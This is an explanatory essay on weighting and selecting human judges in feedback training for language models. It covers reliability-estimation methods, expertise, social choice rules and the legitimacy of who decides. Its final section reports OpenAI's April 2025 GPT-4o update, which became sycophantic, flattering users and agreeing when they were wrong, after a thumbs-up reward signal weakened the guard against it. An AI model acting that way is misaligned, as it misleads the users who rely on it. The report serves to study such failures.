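A small example shows why this can beat a majority vote. Ana, Ben and Carl judge 100 pairs of answers, with no ties. All three agree on 60 pairs. Ana disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 10 and Carl on 25. Measured against the majority, they are 95%, 90% and 75% accurate. But at those accuracies, the odds that Ben and Carl are right when Ana disagrees with them are only 1.4 to 1, so the majority's answer on those five pairs is doubtful. Allowing for that doubt raises Ana's estimated accuracy, which in turn makes the majority's answer more doubtful. If each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, the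 estimates settle at about 98%, 86% and 71%. Ana's answer is then 79% likely to be right on the five pairs where she disagrees with the others.

The method is weak because it uses only the agreement between judges. Accuracies of 2%, 14% and 29% would have produced exactly the same pattern of agreement, and only the initial guess that the majority is usually right rules them out. If most of the judges are bad, the method can give very wrong results.

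Shared errors are just as harmful. Suppose a pharmacist and two novices answer 100 questions about doses. The pharmacist gets them all right. The novices give identical answers, 30 of which are wrong because of a shared misconception. The method rates the novices 100% accurate and the pharmacist 70% accurate. So a developer who uses it on specialist questions still needs some answers from an independent source to check whether the judges rated most accurate really are.

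### Learning the weights while training the model

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item, and developers often pay for only one judgment each. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this requirement by letting the model being trained act as a kind of extra judge. The training data need only record who gave each label. If *e* is a judge's expertise, from 0 to 1, and there are *K* possible labels, the method assumes that

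$$P(\text{judge gives label } y) = e \times P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-e}{K}$$

The judge gives the label the model would predict with probability *e*, and otherwise guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every judge's *e* together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose there are four labels and the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.7. The label then has 96% of its normal effect on the model if *e* is 0.9, and 24% if *e* is 0.1.

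Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this method on four sets of texts that real crowdworkers had labelled. On the three sets where workers varied a lot in quality, it had the best result in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. For spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions with one label per comment, it reached 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. It made no real difference on the fourth set, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled. The researchers had built the first three pools from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so the gaps in quality were larger than a developer would normally see.

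Other tests used three simulated judges on multiple-choice questions. In the hardest version, one judge was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The largest model averaged 64.4% across five sets of questions when trained with REALM, compared with 47.1% for ordinary training and 70.7% for training on correct labels. When all three judges labelled every question, Dawid and Skene's method did very badly, as expected given its weakness. On one set with four choices, a mid-sized model trained on its labels scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one trained with REALM scored 56.6%.

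The expertise estimates are unreliable when there are only two choices. On a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the method gave the best judge an expertise of 0.28, which corresponds to being right 64% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time should get 0.8, because random guesses are right half the time. The trained model was still far more accurate than with ordinary training (76.5% against 26.3% for the largest model), but that comparison overstates the method's advantage because it includes judges who are right 10% of the time. On a two-choice question, such a judge picks the wrong answer almost every time, which few real people do. The unreliable estimates matter here because preference comparisons are normally two-choice questions.

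Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use a similar idea on preference comparisons. Their method calculates the probability that each label is correct. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability *m* of being better, and the judge's estimated reliability is *η*, that probability is

$$w = \frac{m\,\eta}{m\,\eta + (1-m)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then uses the label with weight *w* and its opposite with weight 1 − *w*. On MultiPref, which has judgments from 227 people, this raised a small Llama model's win rate against a fixed reference from 39.3% to 44.4%, as scored by an AI. The method also gained up to 7 points on data that didn't record who judged what, where the researchers treated all labels as coming from one judge. So at least part of the benefit comes from discounting labels to which the model assigns low probability, rather than from knowing which judges are good.

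Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model were badly misaligned, because it would then put high confidence in wrong labels. Something similar could happen with a good model that lacks one fact. Suppose the ward assistant starts out 97% sure that a dosing answer is better with the line about asking a doctor. A nurse with an estimated reliability of 0.9 judges the answer better without it. The formula gives the nurse's judgment a 22% chance of being correct, so training mostly favors keeping the line. If many nurses make the same complaint, their estimated reliability falls too. The method therefore discounts an expert's feedback when it contradicts what the model has already learned, which is when that feedback is most valuable.

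### Why a less consistent judge can be more informative

A fixed accuracy for each judge is a simplification, because anyone is more likely to be right when one answer is much better than the other. The rationality parameter, beta, allows for this. It multiplies the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A judge with a beta of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high beta almost always picks the better answer. The log odds that a judge picks the better answer equal beta times the gap in quality between the answers. A judge who is right 90% of the time when the gap is 1 is therefore right only 61% of the time when it is 0.2, so the best weight for a judge depends on the question as well as the person.

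Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that it is often better for a developer to ask a judge with a lower beta than the one with the highest, because a judge's mistakes carry information about how much better one option is than the other.

| Judge | Picks the better answer when the gap is 0.2 | Picks the better answer when the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
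| Beta of 50 | More than 99.9% of the time | More than 99.9% of the time |
| Beta of 5 | 73% of the time | 99% of the time |

The first judge's choices look the same in both cases, so they show which answer is better but not by how much. If the second judge picks A in 73 of 100 similar comparisons, the developer can estimate that the gap is about 0.2. The most informative judge for measuring a gap that the developer already roughly knows has a beta of about 2.4 divided by the gap, and so picks the better answer about 92% of the time. A much noisier judge's choices also reveal little about the size of the gap.

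How much better one option is than another matters when the model has to make tradeoffs. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student, who values applied papers most, then benchmark papers, then theory papers. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, and another has 20% applied and 80% benchmark. If the three types are worth 8, 5 and 1, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If applied papers are worth only 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The ranking of the paper types is the same in both cases, so comparing them can't settle which conference to recommend, even if the professor doing it never makes mistakes.

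Before each question, Barnett and colleagues' method estimates how much each judge's answer would improve the current estimate, and selects the judge whose answer should improve it most. They tested it in a simulation of learning what people value in restaurants, with 21 judges whose betas, which measure consistency, ranged from 0 to 4. It learned the values more accurately than always using the most consistent judge or picking judges at random. It chose consistent judges at first, to find out which restaurants were better, and noisier ones later, to find out by how much.

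The result depends above all on knowing each judge's beta, but a judge's choices show only beta multiplied by the gap in quality between the two answers. Picking the better answer 73% of the time could mean a beta of 5 and a gap of 0.2, or a beta of 1 and a gap of 1. Freedman and colleagues show that a developer can at least compare judges by giving them the same pair many times. If one judge picks the better answer 73% of the time and another 95%, the second has about three times the beta. In their simulation with true betas of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. They call this accurate, but it means a typical error of about 0.25, which is large compared with 0.01. Real people would also remember the pair, so a developer would have to use many similar questions instead.

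Barnett and colleagues also assume that beta stays constant, that all judges want the same thing, and that mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in quality between answers grows. The last assumption fails for the novices developers worry about most. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose in fluent prose is far worse than a safe one, yet 70% of novices might prefer it. Under the formula, the dangerous answer would then score slightly higher. So random mistakes can be informative, but the finding doesn't justify hiring judges who are easily misled.

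### Judges who are experts on only some topics

Giving each judge a single weight is also wrong when competence varies by topic. Suppose a pharmacist is right 95% of the time about doses and 60% about contracts, and answers equal numbers of questions about each. The pharmacist's overall accuracy is 77.5%, which gives a weight of 1.24 for both topics. The right weights are 2.94 for doses and 0.41 for contracts.

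Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model differences in expertise by letting beta, the judge's assumed reliability, depend on the question. They trained simulated robots with feedback from four simulated judges, each reliable about a different range of behaviour. Always asking the judge with the highest beta for the question, instead of choosing judges at random, raised a walking robot's average reward from 259 to 890 and that of a cart balancing a pole from 396 to 756. The cart result is weak, since each average covers only five runs and the standard deviations are above 330.

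Their system was given each judge's beta for every question, which no developer would know for real people. The gains therefore show the benefit of knowing expertise perfectly, and a real system would get only part of it. Preliminary attempts suggested that learning the betas is hard.

Some comparisons fall outside everybody's expertise. A pharmacist can compare two answers about a dose, but probably not a dosing answer with a legal one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried asking only about pairs of similar behaviours, to keep each question within one judge's expertise. This helped the walker slightly but hurt the cart, perhaps because very similar pairs teach the system little. Choosing similar pairs whose scores were still uncertain worked well for both.

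REALM handles topics more simply, by giving each judge a separate expertise value for each type of question. When the three simulated judges had different specialities and the topics were known in advance, this improved the largest model's accuracy by up to 11.75 points. With real data, 200 judges and 10 topics would require 2,000 estimates, many based on only a few judgments. The sensible approach is to start from each judge's overall accuracy and move toward their accuracy on the topic as judgments accumulate, just as a ward's preferences can be blended with the global average.

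### Deciding whom to pay, and when to stop asking

Weights also affect spending. Seventeen novices may cost less than one expert and be just as accurate if their errors are independent, but if they share the misconception, only the expert can reach 90% accuracy.

Freedman and colleagues treat the decision as part of a larger problem, in which the system chooses at each step whether to act on its current beliefs, and gain whatever that action is worth, or pay a judge to compare two outcomes. Asking costs money and postpones useful work, but acting too early means repeating a mistake. Their method, active teacher selection, simulates possible futures for each option and chooses the option with the highest expected benefit, taking into account each judge's beta and price.

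In tests on 20 versions of the conference problem, active selection earned more reward than systems that gather feedback for a fixed period and then stop, which is roughly how developers usually train chatbots. It asked fewer questions at the start than those systems and kept asking occasionally. A version that chose when to ask but got a random judge each time did much worse and typically failed to identify the best conference.

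In a second test, the "judges" were ways of detecting COVID-19 in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey ($1.20, beta 0.36), an antigen test ($42, beta 1.32) and a laboratory test ($62, beta 2.54). Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A system that vaccinated people at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it spent nothing on tests, but it never learned which vaccine worked. Fixed schedules found the best vaccine but overspent on tests.

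These problems are tiny compared with training a chatbot. The method tracks every possible combination of values, which works for three paper types but is impossible for a large neural network. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the reasoning could still inform simpler rules. For the ward assistant, such a rule might send a question to a pharmacist only when cheaper judges disagree and the answer would change what the assistant does.

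### Weighting by agreement

A developer can also weight the comparisons instead of the people, so that the model learns more from pairs on which good judges agree. This is the idea behind reliability-guided preference optimization, the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It first uses Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate the right label for each pair and a reliability score for each judge, and discards pairs that it classifies as ties. For the others, it adds up the reliability scores on each side, ignoring tie votes, and converts the split into a consistency score *s*, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the two sides are equal. The pair's weight in training is

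$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$$

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at its default of 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable judges has a weight of 0.51, so it still counts more than half as much.

The method also understates the difference between good and bad judges at this stage, because it weights them in proportion to their reliability. A judge with a score of 0.9 counts 1.4 times as much as one with 0.65, but for judges who are right 90% and 65% of the time, the best weights differ by a factor of 3.5. This affects only the measure of agreement, since the estimated labels already use each judge's full record.

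The gains were mostly modest. On MultiPref, a small Llama model's win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%, and without the agreement weights it was 45.4%, so most of the benefit came from better labels. In a few comparisons the method made the model slightly worse. On the other data set, HelpSteer2, one training method cut the Llama model's win rate on a different test from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding the reliability steps raised it only to 25.6%, though the model did better than the original when the score was adjusted for length.

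A low reliability score doesn't always mean a bad judge. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its judges, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one judge, and "judge 3" may be many different people.

The procedure also classified more pairs as ties than simple voting did, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2. Discarding a real tie does little harm, but the discarded and low-weight pairs tend to be those where taste matters. For example, a pair of explanations of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, got a high weight because all four judges preferred the same one, while a pair about how to keep food warm got a low weight. The model therefore learns mainly from questions on which people agree, and its behavior on the others tends to stay as it was.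 That may be a reasonable default, but nobody has asked users whether they like that behavior.

### Questions without a right answer

The best-weight formula depends on the probability that a judge is right. If reasonable people differ about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, there is no such probability. Nitzan and Paroush limit their result to people with "identical objectives" who differ only in ability, and Freedman and colleagues say that combining different values is outside the scope of their work.

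The estimation methods assign accuracy scores even when judges differ in preference. Suppose 70 judges always prefer the blunt reply and 30 always prefer the gentle one. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote and labels the blunt reply correct every time, so it scores the 70 as always right and the 30 as always wrong. The 30 are rated the worst judges in the pool even though they were perfectly consistent, and their preference disappears from the training data.

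On such questions, a weight is a share of the decision. Suppose 20 nurses and 100 patients judge the ward assistant, and the developer gives each nurse a weight of 2.20 and each patient 0.62, based on their scores on a test about doses. The nurses are 17% of the judges but have 42% of the total weight. That share is reasonable for judging whether a dose is correct, but the test results don't justify it for deciding how much risk patients should accept in exchange for shorter answers.

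Influence can also be more unequal than the weights. The expert who votes with three novices has 54% of the total weight and so decides every result, which leaves the novices with no influence despite their 46%. A developer who wants each group to have some influence has to check how often each group's votes would change the result.

Weighting judges by estimated reliability can cause the same problem in factual questions. Freedman and colleagues warn that these estimates could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system that chooses its own judges could rarely ask some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for this bias and setting rules for dividing questions among judges. Those safeguards are easier to apply if the developer separates the two kinds of question from the start, using tested weights for factual ones, such as whether the tablet can be halved,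 and an openly chosen division of votes for others, such as whether the reply should mention a doctor.

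## Deciding who may judge context and expertise

Someone has to decide which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of choice. When a nurse marks down the line "ask your doctor before changing the dose", someone also has to decide whether the complaint should apply only on hospital wards and whether the nurse counts as an expert on the point. These two decisions can matter more than the nurse's rating, because the same thumbs-down could change answers for a dozen colleagues or for everyone. The company that trains the model usually makes both decisions, often just by pooling the data.

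### Six candidates

The developer is the only candidate who sees feedback from every setting. Its staff can notice that a warning annoys nurses but helps people at home, which neither group can see alone. The developer also controls the model, so giving it the decision keeps power and responsibility together. But its staff know little about hospital wards and have a financial interest in the decision. One global model is cheaper than several, and it is tempting to remove a warning that irritates paying customers even if it occasionally prevents harm.

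The hospital knows which orders allow a nurse to halve a tablet and which staff are licensed to do it. It may also be liable for a wrong dose, which gives it a reason to be careful. But liability can also distort its judgment, since managers who fear lawsuits may want a warning on every reply whether or not anyone reads it. The hospital also has no standing to decide what people elsewhere should read. There is a good case for letting it narrow the scope of its staff's feedback, but none for letting it widen that scope.

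The nurse knows the reason for the thumbs-down, and a single question ("only on wards?") would often settle how far it should apply. The best argument against letting the nurse decide is that people who want a result have a reason to overstate their case. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for ratings. Suppose three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, which averages 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person wants. Using the median removes the incentive, because it is 6 either way. A nurse who is tired of warnings could likewise claim that nobody needs them.

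A professional body, such as a nursing regulator, can test competence, withdraw a licence and make decisions without regard to the chatbot's sales. But it certifies people for a whole occupation, and a licence to carry out dosing orders is weak evidence that the holder knows what a patient will understand. Professions also benefit from concluding that their own members must check everything.

A wrong dose harms patients, and they may notice problems that professionals overlook. González Barman and colleagues cite the coronavirus pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped expose an excessive focus on health over concerns such as social justice. But it is hard to find someone to speak for patients, because the most active members of a patients' group may be unusually ill or unusually well informed. Being at risk from a wrong dose also doesn't give patients the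 knowledge to identify the right one.

The public has a claim to judge because the assistant answers everyone, including people who never gave feedback. Most members of a random panel would have no commercial or professional stake, but they would know almost nothing about hospital wards. Convening a panel over one sentence in a reply about dosing would also be impractical. A panel would be more useful for settling a general question, such as how much inconvenience is acceptable to protect a rare careless reader.

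### How a novice can tell which expert to trust

Whoever decides will often have to choose between people who claim to know. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts when the novice can't rely on any opinion of their own about the subject. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people, and the skill to apply them to new questions.

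Suppose two pharmacists disagree about whether ward nurses can safely do without the warning, and the developer's staff have no medical training. The table shows how Goldman's five sources of evidence apply to the two pharmacists.

| Source of evidence | What the staff could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether one pharmacist answers every objection and the other doesn't | The staff can't check most of the premises, and a polished speaker may only look better informed |
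| Agreement from other experts | Ask more pharmacists | They may all be repeating one source |
| Ratings and credentials | Check licences and training | Credentials mostly show agreement with the people who award them |
| Interests and biases | Find out who pays each pharmacist | A whole field can share a bias, which is hard to see from outside |
| Track record | Compare past answers with what happened | Novices can seldom get hold of the record |

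Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement is easy to overrate. Let H be the claim that nurses don't need the warning, and X and Y the events that the first and second pharmacist endorse it. Hearing both endorsements multiplies the odds on H by

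$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first pharmacist would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. If a second pharmacist is equally accurate and works independently, their two endorsements together multiply the odds by 16. But if the second agrees with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second endorsement adds nothing, and neither would a hundred more from colleagues who defer in the same way. Agreement can still help without being fully independent. A second pharmacist who agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false doubles the odds again, for a total multiplier of 8. The developer should therefore ask how each person reached their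 view before counting how many agree.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can do this. Scientists rightly depend on one another, as when a biologist who doesn't study evolution accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Telling healthy dependence from herd behaviour takes knowledge of the field, which the novice lacks by definition. Arguments are no better a guide, because skilled debaters, including those an industry pays, will outperform genuine experts who debate badly. Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's criteria to extend their trust from good sources to new ones, but that the criteria don't help someone who trusts the wrong sources to begin with. This seems right, so a company that picks its medical advisers first and then asks them whom else to consult may not be able to correct a bad first choice.

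Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Jurors cannot look up the records of rival witnesses, but developers can test each candidate on hundreds of questions with checkable answers. Such tests work well for doses but badly for the value of a warning, because serious mistakes are rare and those that a warning prevents go unreported.

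### Expertise without a certificate

Credentials can also miss people who know the subject from experience. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes several kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to contribute to a field. Someone with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with those who do the work, but couldn't do it themselves. Referred expertise comes from having done related work, as when a physicist manages a project outside their own speciality. On the ward, the nurse has contributory expertise in giving medicines. A member of the developer's staff who spends months with nurses might acquire interactional expertise.

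Collins and Evans take their main example from a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers kept sheep. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and they had long experience of sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers knew more than the scientists in some respects. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" for such people because they consider them experts without certificates.

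Two groups can combine what they know if just one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that group is then responsible for combining it properly. In the farmers' case, the scientists needed to learn to listen to the farmers, who didn't need to learn radiation science. Likewise, nurses shouldn't have to learn how reward models work. If the developer's staff can't follow what nurses tell them, Collins and Evans would advise bringing in someone who understands both sides to represent the nurses.

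Counting experience as expertise broadens the pool of experts without including everybody. Experts by experience form small groups, and Collins and Evans keep these groups' rights separate from those of stakeholders, who have a claim because the decision affects them. A patient who has halved the same tablets for ten years may be an expert on how people misread the instructions, while one who received the prescription yesterday is only a stakeholder. The first patient's view should carry extra weight on the factual question of how people go wrong, but both have an equal claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable. Someone still has to decide which fields count, and Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about why astronomy qualifies and astrology doesn't.

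Their distinction also helps assess a claim that both Coyne and Arzberger and colleagues take from feminist philosophy, that people's social position can let them notice what outsiders miss. The Cumbrian case partly supports this. The farmers had dealt with the nuclear plant's authorities for years and had learned to question official statements, which a newcomer would not have done. But what they knew came from working there, and someone from the same social group who had never kept sheep would not have known it. So a developer looking for overlooked harms should recruit people who have lived through the situation, and shouldn't assume that any member of an affected group can speak to it.

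### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

Whether to keep a warning that irritates a thousand nurses but protects one careless reader is partly a moral question. If moral experts exist, the developer could give an ethicist's answer extra weight. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that they do, because someone who understands moral concepts, reasons well and has time to gather the facts is more likely than others to reach a sound conclusion. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) give reasons for doubt in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and so do ethical theories. It is also uncertain whether moral facts exist, whether they would hold for everyone, and how anyone could know them.

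Goldman's best test also fails for moral questions, because no later event will show everyone who was right. Without that check, a developer can hardly tell a moral expert from a confident person with a philosophy degree.

Goldman does allow for a weaker kind of expert, someone who knows the evidence and arguments in a field without necessarily being right about its main questions. Ethicists fit that description well. An ethicist might point out that the company protects careless readers of medical answers but not of financial ones, or that nobody has considered patients who read English poorly. A developer can pay ethicists for this advice without giving them extra votes.

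### What would make the decision legitimate

If nobody can prove which rule is right, a developer can't defend its choice with a proof. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap, and describe democratic approaches as an attempt to fill it by giving everyone affected a say. They add that training on human feedback isn't inherently democratic, since a committee of professors can provide the judgments as easily as the public can.

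They think the argument that democracy gives better results is incomplete. People may know best what is good for them, but advocates would have to show that democracy leaves people better off, and people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Large groups can be more accurate than small ones, but a large group of experts would have the same advantage. The argument also assumes that there is a correct answer, and doubt about that was part of the reason for turning to democracy.

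Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in the argument that giving everyone a say prevents illegitimate coercion. It succeeds only if a model's training can really coerce its users, the coercion would be illegitimate, a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and rule by experts could not. In the ward assistant example, the first condition is more likely to hold for the nurse, who may have to use whatever the hospital bought, than for a person at home, who can ignore the warning or open another chatbot. The argument therefore gives the nurse a stronger claim to a say than the general public, though the public's claim would grow if one company supplied every assistant. This fits Steingrüber and Baum's suggestion of combining expert judgment and public input with safeguards against monopoly.

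They divide setting a rule into three steps: finding the relevant reasons, judging the strength of each, and combining them. Different people can do each step. Nurses and patients could list the reasons for and against the warning, pharmacists could estimate how often readers halve a dose dangerously, and a panel or an accountable company could weigh the reasons together and decide.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects to broadening public participation in AI at all. The paper argues that broader participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with institutions that already govern technology, and uses resources in ways that create injustice. It adds that participation brings moral oversights of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would rather make existing administration more democratic. This proposal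 is persuasive for medicines, because regulators who answer to elected governments could set a rule on dosing warnings for every assistant. It is less persuasive for matters that no regulator covers, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general that eight of their common arguments are misconceptions, but accept that people still disagree about what democratizing AI means.

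### Choosing how to count

Conitzer and colleagues approach the question through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They start with everyone a system affects and suggest ways to choose a smaller group to ask. Developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Conitzer and colleagues expect choosing people in these ways to be fairer, to give more accurate answers about facts and to win wider acceptance.

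Anonymity is a standard requirement in social choice theory. It means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots, so giving experts more weight violates it. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the requirement should apply to AI feedback, but anonymity suits questions of acceptable risk better than questions of fact.

Even with a perfect sample and equal votes, someone has to choose the counting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options:

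| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda count, the rule that ordinary reward training approximates, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Because these results form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest, A's win over B, which leaves B as the winner.

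Developers can change the voting rule without realising it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that many developers reduce the votes on each pair of answers to the majority choice before training. In the idealised case, this ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, each of the three options wins one, so they would tie. The engineer who prepared the data would therefore have decided the result, even if the public had cast every vote.

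### Who answers for the result

Deferring to annotators also affects who takes the blame. Misattribution occurs when a company claims to have deferred to its annotators more than it did, and Coyne compares this to what the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering". Arzberger and colleagues cite research that found general ethical guidelines encourage software developers to pass ethical responsibility to third parties.

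Suppose an assistant stops warning people not to split a certain tablet, and a reader at home splits one and is harmed. Whoever decided to apply the annotators' judgments to everyone is responsible for that harm, and it hardly matters if thousands of qualified nurses taught the model to leave out the warning. Annotators usually can't see how a company will use their answers, so they can't reasonably be held responsible for that use.

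Coyne notes that keeping decisions with developers ensures someone remains responsible, but also sees a risk of elitism and paternalism. A company can address both concerns by accepting outside decisions and still answering for how it carries them out, as a government department does when it administers a law it didn't write.

### Procedures that people have tried

In jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues, the builder of a classifier picks its jury. The system learns how each annotator in a data set labels items and uses this to predict the jury's verdict, so the jurors don't vote in person. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

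The practitioner could easily settle the ward's question by choosing who sits on the jury, even though the annotators supply the opinions. Suppose 80% of nurses and 25% of people at home would drop the warning. A jury of eight nurses and four people at home should give about seven of its twelve votes for dropping it. A jury of four nurses and eight people at home should give about five.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gave the public a larger role in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The team turned the popular proposals into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution that Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public's version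 showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

Participants wrote the statements, but Anthropic's researchers made the final decisions. They merged similar statements, reworded them for training and set the level of agreement that a statement needed. Voters fell into two opinion groups, and the constitution excluded statements that divided them. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it gives a developer no guidance on contested questions, where it most needs outside authority.

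In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their choices. It then compared the results with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and put off or rejected others, so the public's role was advisory.

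Agreement with an existing policy is also weaker support than it looks, because people who rank four answers can't ask for a fifth or object to the choice of prompts. None of these three procedures required the organisation that ran it to follow the results, so in Coyne's terms they produced evidence about people's views but gave those people little authority.

### Reasons, appeals and published criteria

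Developers will probably keep making most of these decisions for now, so it is important that other people can check them. The simplest safeguard is a written reason for each decision about scope or expertise. The reason for the nurse's complaint might read, "This complaint applies to hospital staff whose standing orders let nurses adjust this drug. The judges are registered nurses who give it regularly. We have no evidence about readers at home." Writing that last sentence would probably have kept the company from applying the complaint to everyone. Nobody can write a reason for each of millions of clicks, but one reason can cover every judgment of the same kind.

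People also need a way to contest the decision. The nurse might say the company had taken a remark about wards to apply to everyone. A patients' group might ask the company to restore the warning, and an annotator might object to losing work for disagreeing with the majority. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear the case. A professional body could review a dispute about competence, but people who represent those bearing the risk should review a dispute about how much risk is acceptable.

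Appeals are of little use if nobody can undo the decision, and removing the effect of feedback from a trained model may take another round of training. So it makes sense to keep contested feedback local until someone has settled the appeal. Reports of danger are an exception. If a nurse says that the assistant doubled a dose, the company should immediately check the assistant's answers for all users and decide later how widely the feedback applies.

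Publishing the selection criteria lets outsiders find problems that the developer missed. Coyne could criticise the InstructGPT project in detail because Ouyang and colleagues had described how they screened their contractors. A useful notice would list the qualifications and tests for judges, the number of judges from each group, any weights and the counting rule. But candidates may prepare for the test instead of learning the subject. Goldman makes a related point about court cases, where well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The developer can limit such coaching by keeping the test questions secret and replacing them regularly.

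## Checking the trained model for signs of a wrong choice

Written reasons and appeals only help with mistakes that somebody notices. A developer who has applied feedback too widely, or given the wrong judges too much weight, will often see nothing odd in the training data. The signs appear later, in the trained model's replies, and differ for each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Sign in the trained model | Test |
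|---|---|---|
| Local feedback applied to everyone | Replies change for people who never gave that feedback | Ask the same question with and without the original setting |
| Feedback kept too local | One group still gets a factual error that the model no longer makes with others | Compare error rates on facts across groups |
| Novices count for too much on facts | Users approve more replies and fewer are accurate | Blind expert ratings beside user ratings |
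| Experts count for too much on clarity or taste | Experts approve and the intended readers misunderstand | Have readers explain what they would do next |
| All the judges share a blind spot | Everyone approves more and results don't improve | Outcomes, independent tests and planted errors |

Average user approval is a poor test for most of these, because training pushes approval up whether or not the replies get better.

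### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such mistake in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a new approach to memory and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong.

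OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked a small number of users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Experienced staff who know the company's written standards for model behaviour also talk to each new version. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were partly about tone. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results, and it released the update.

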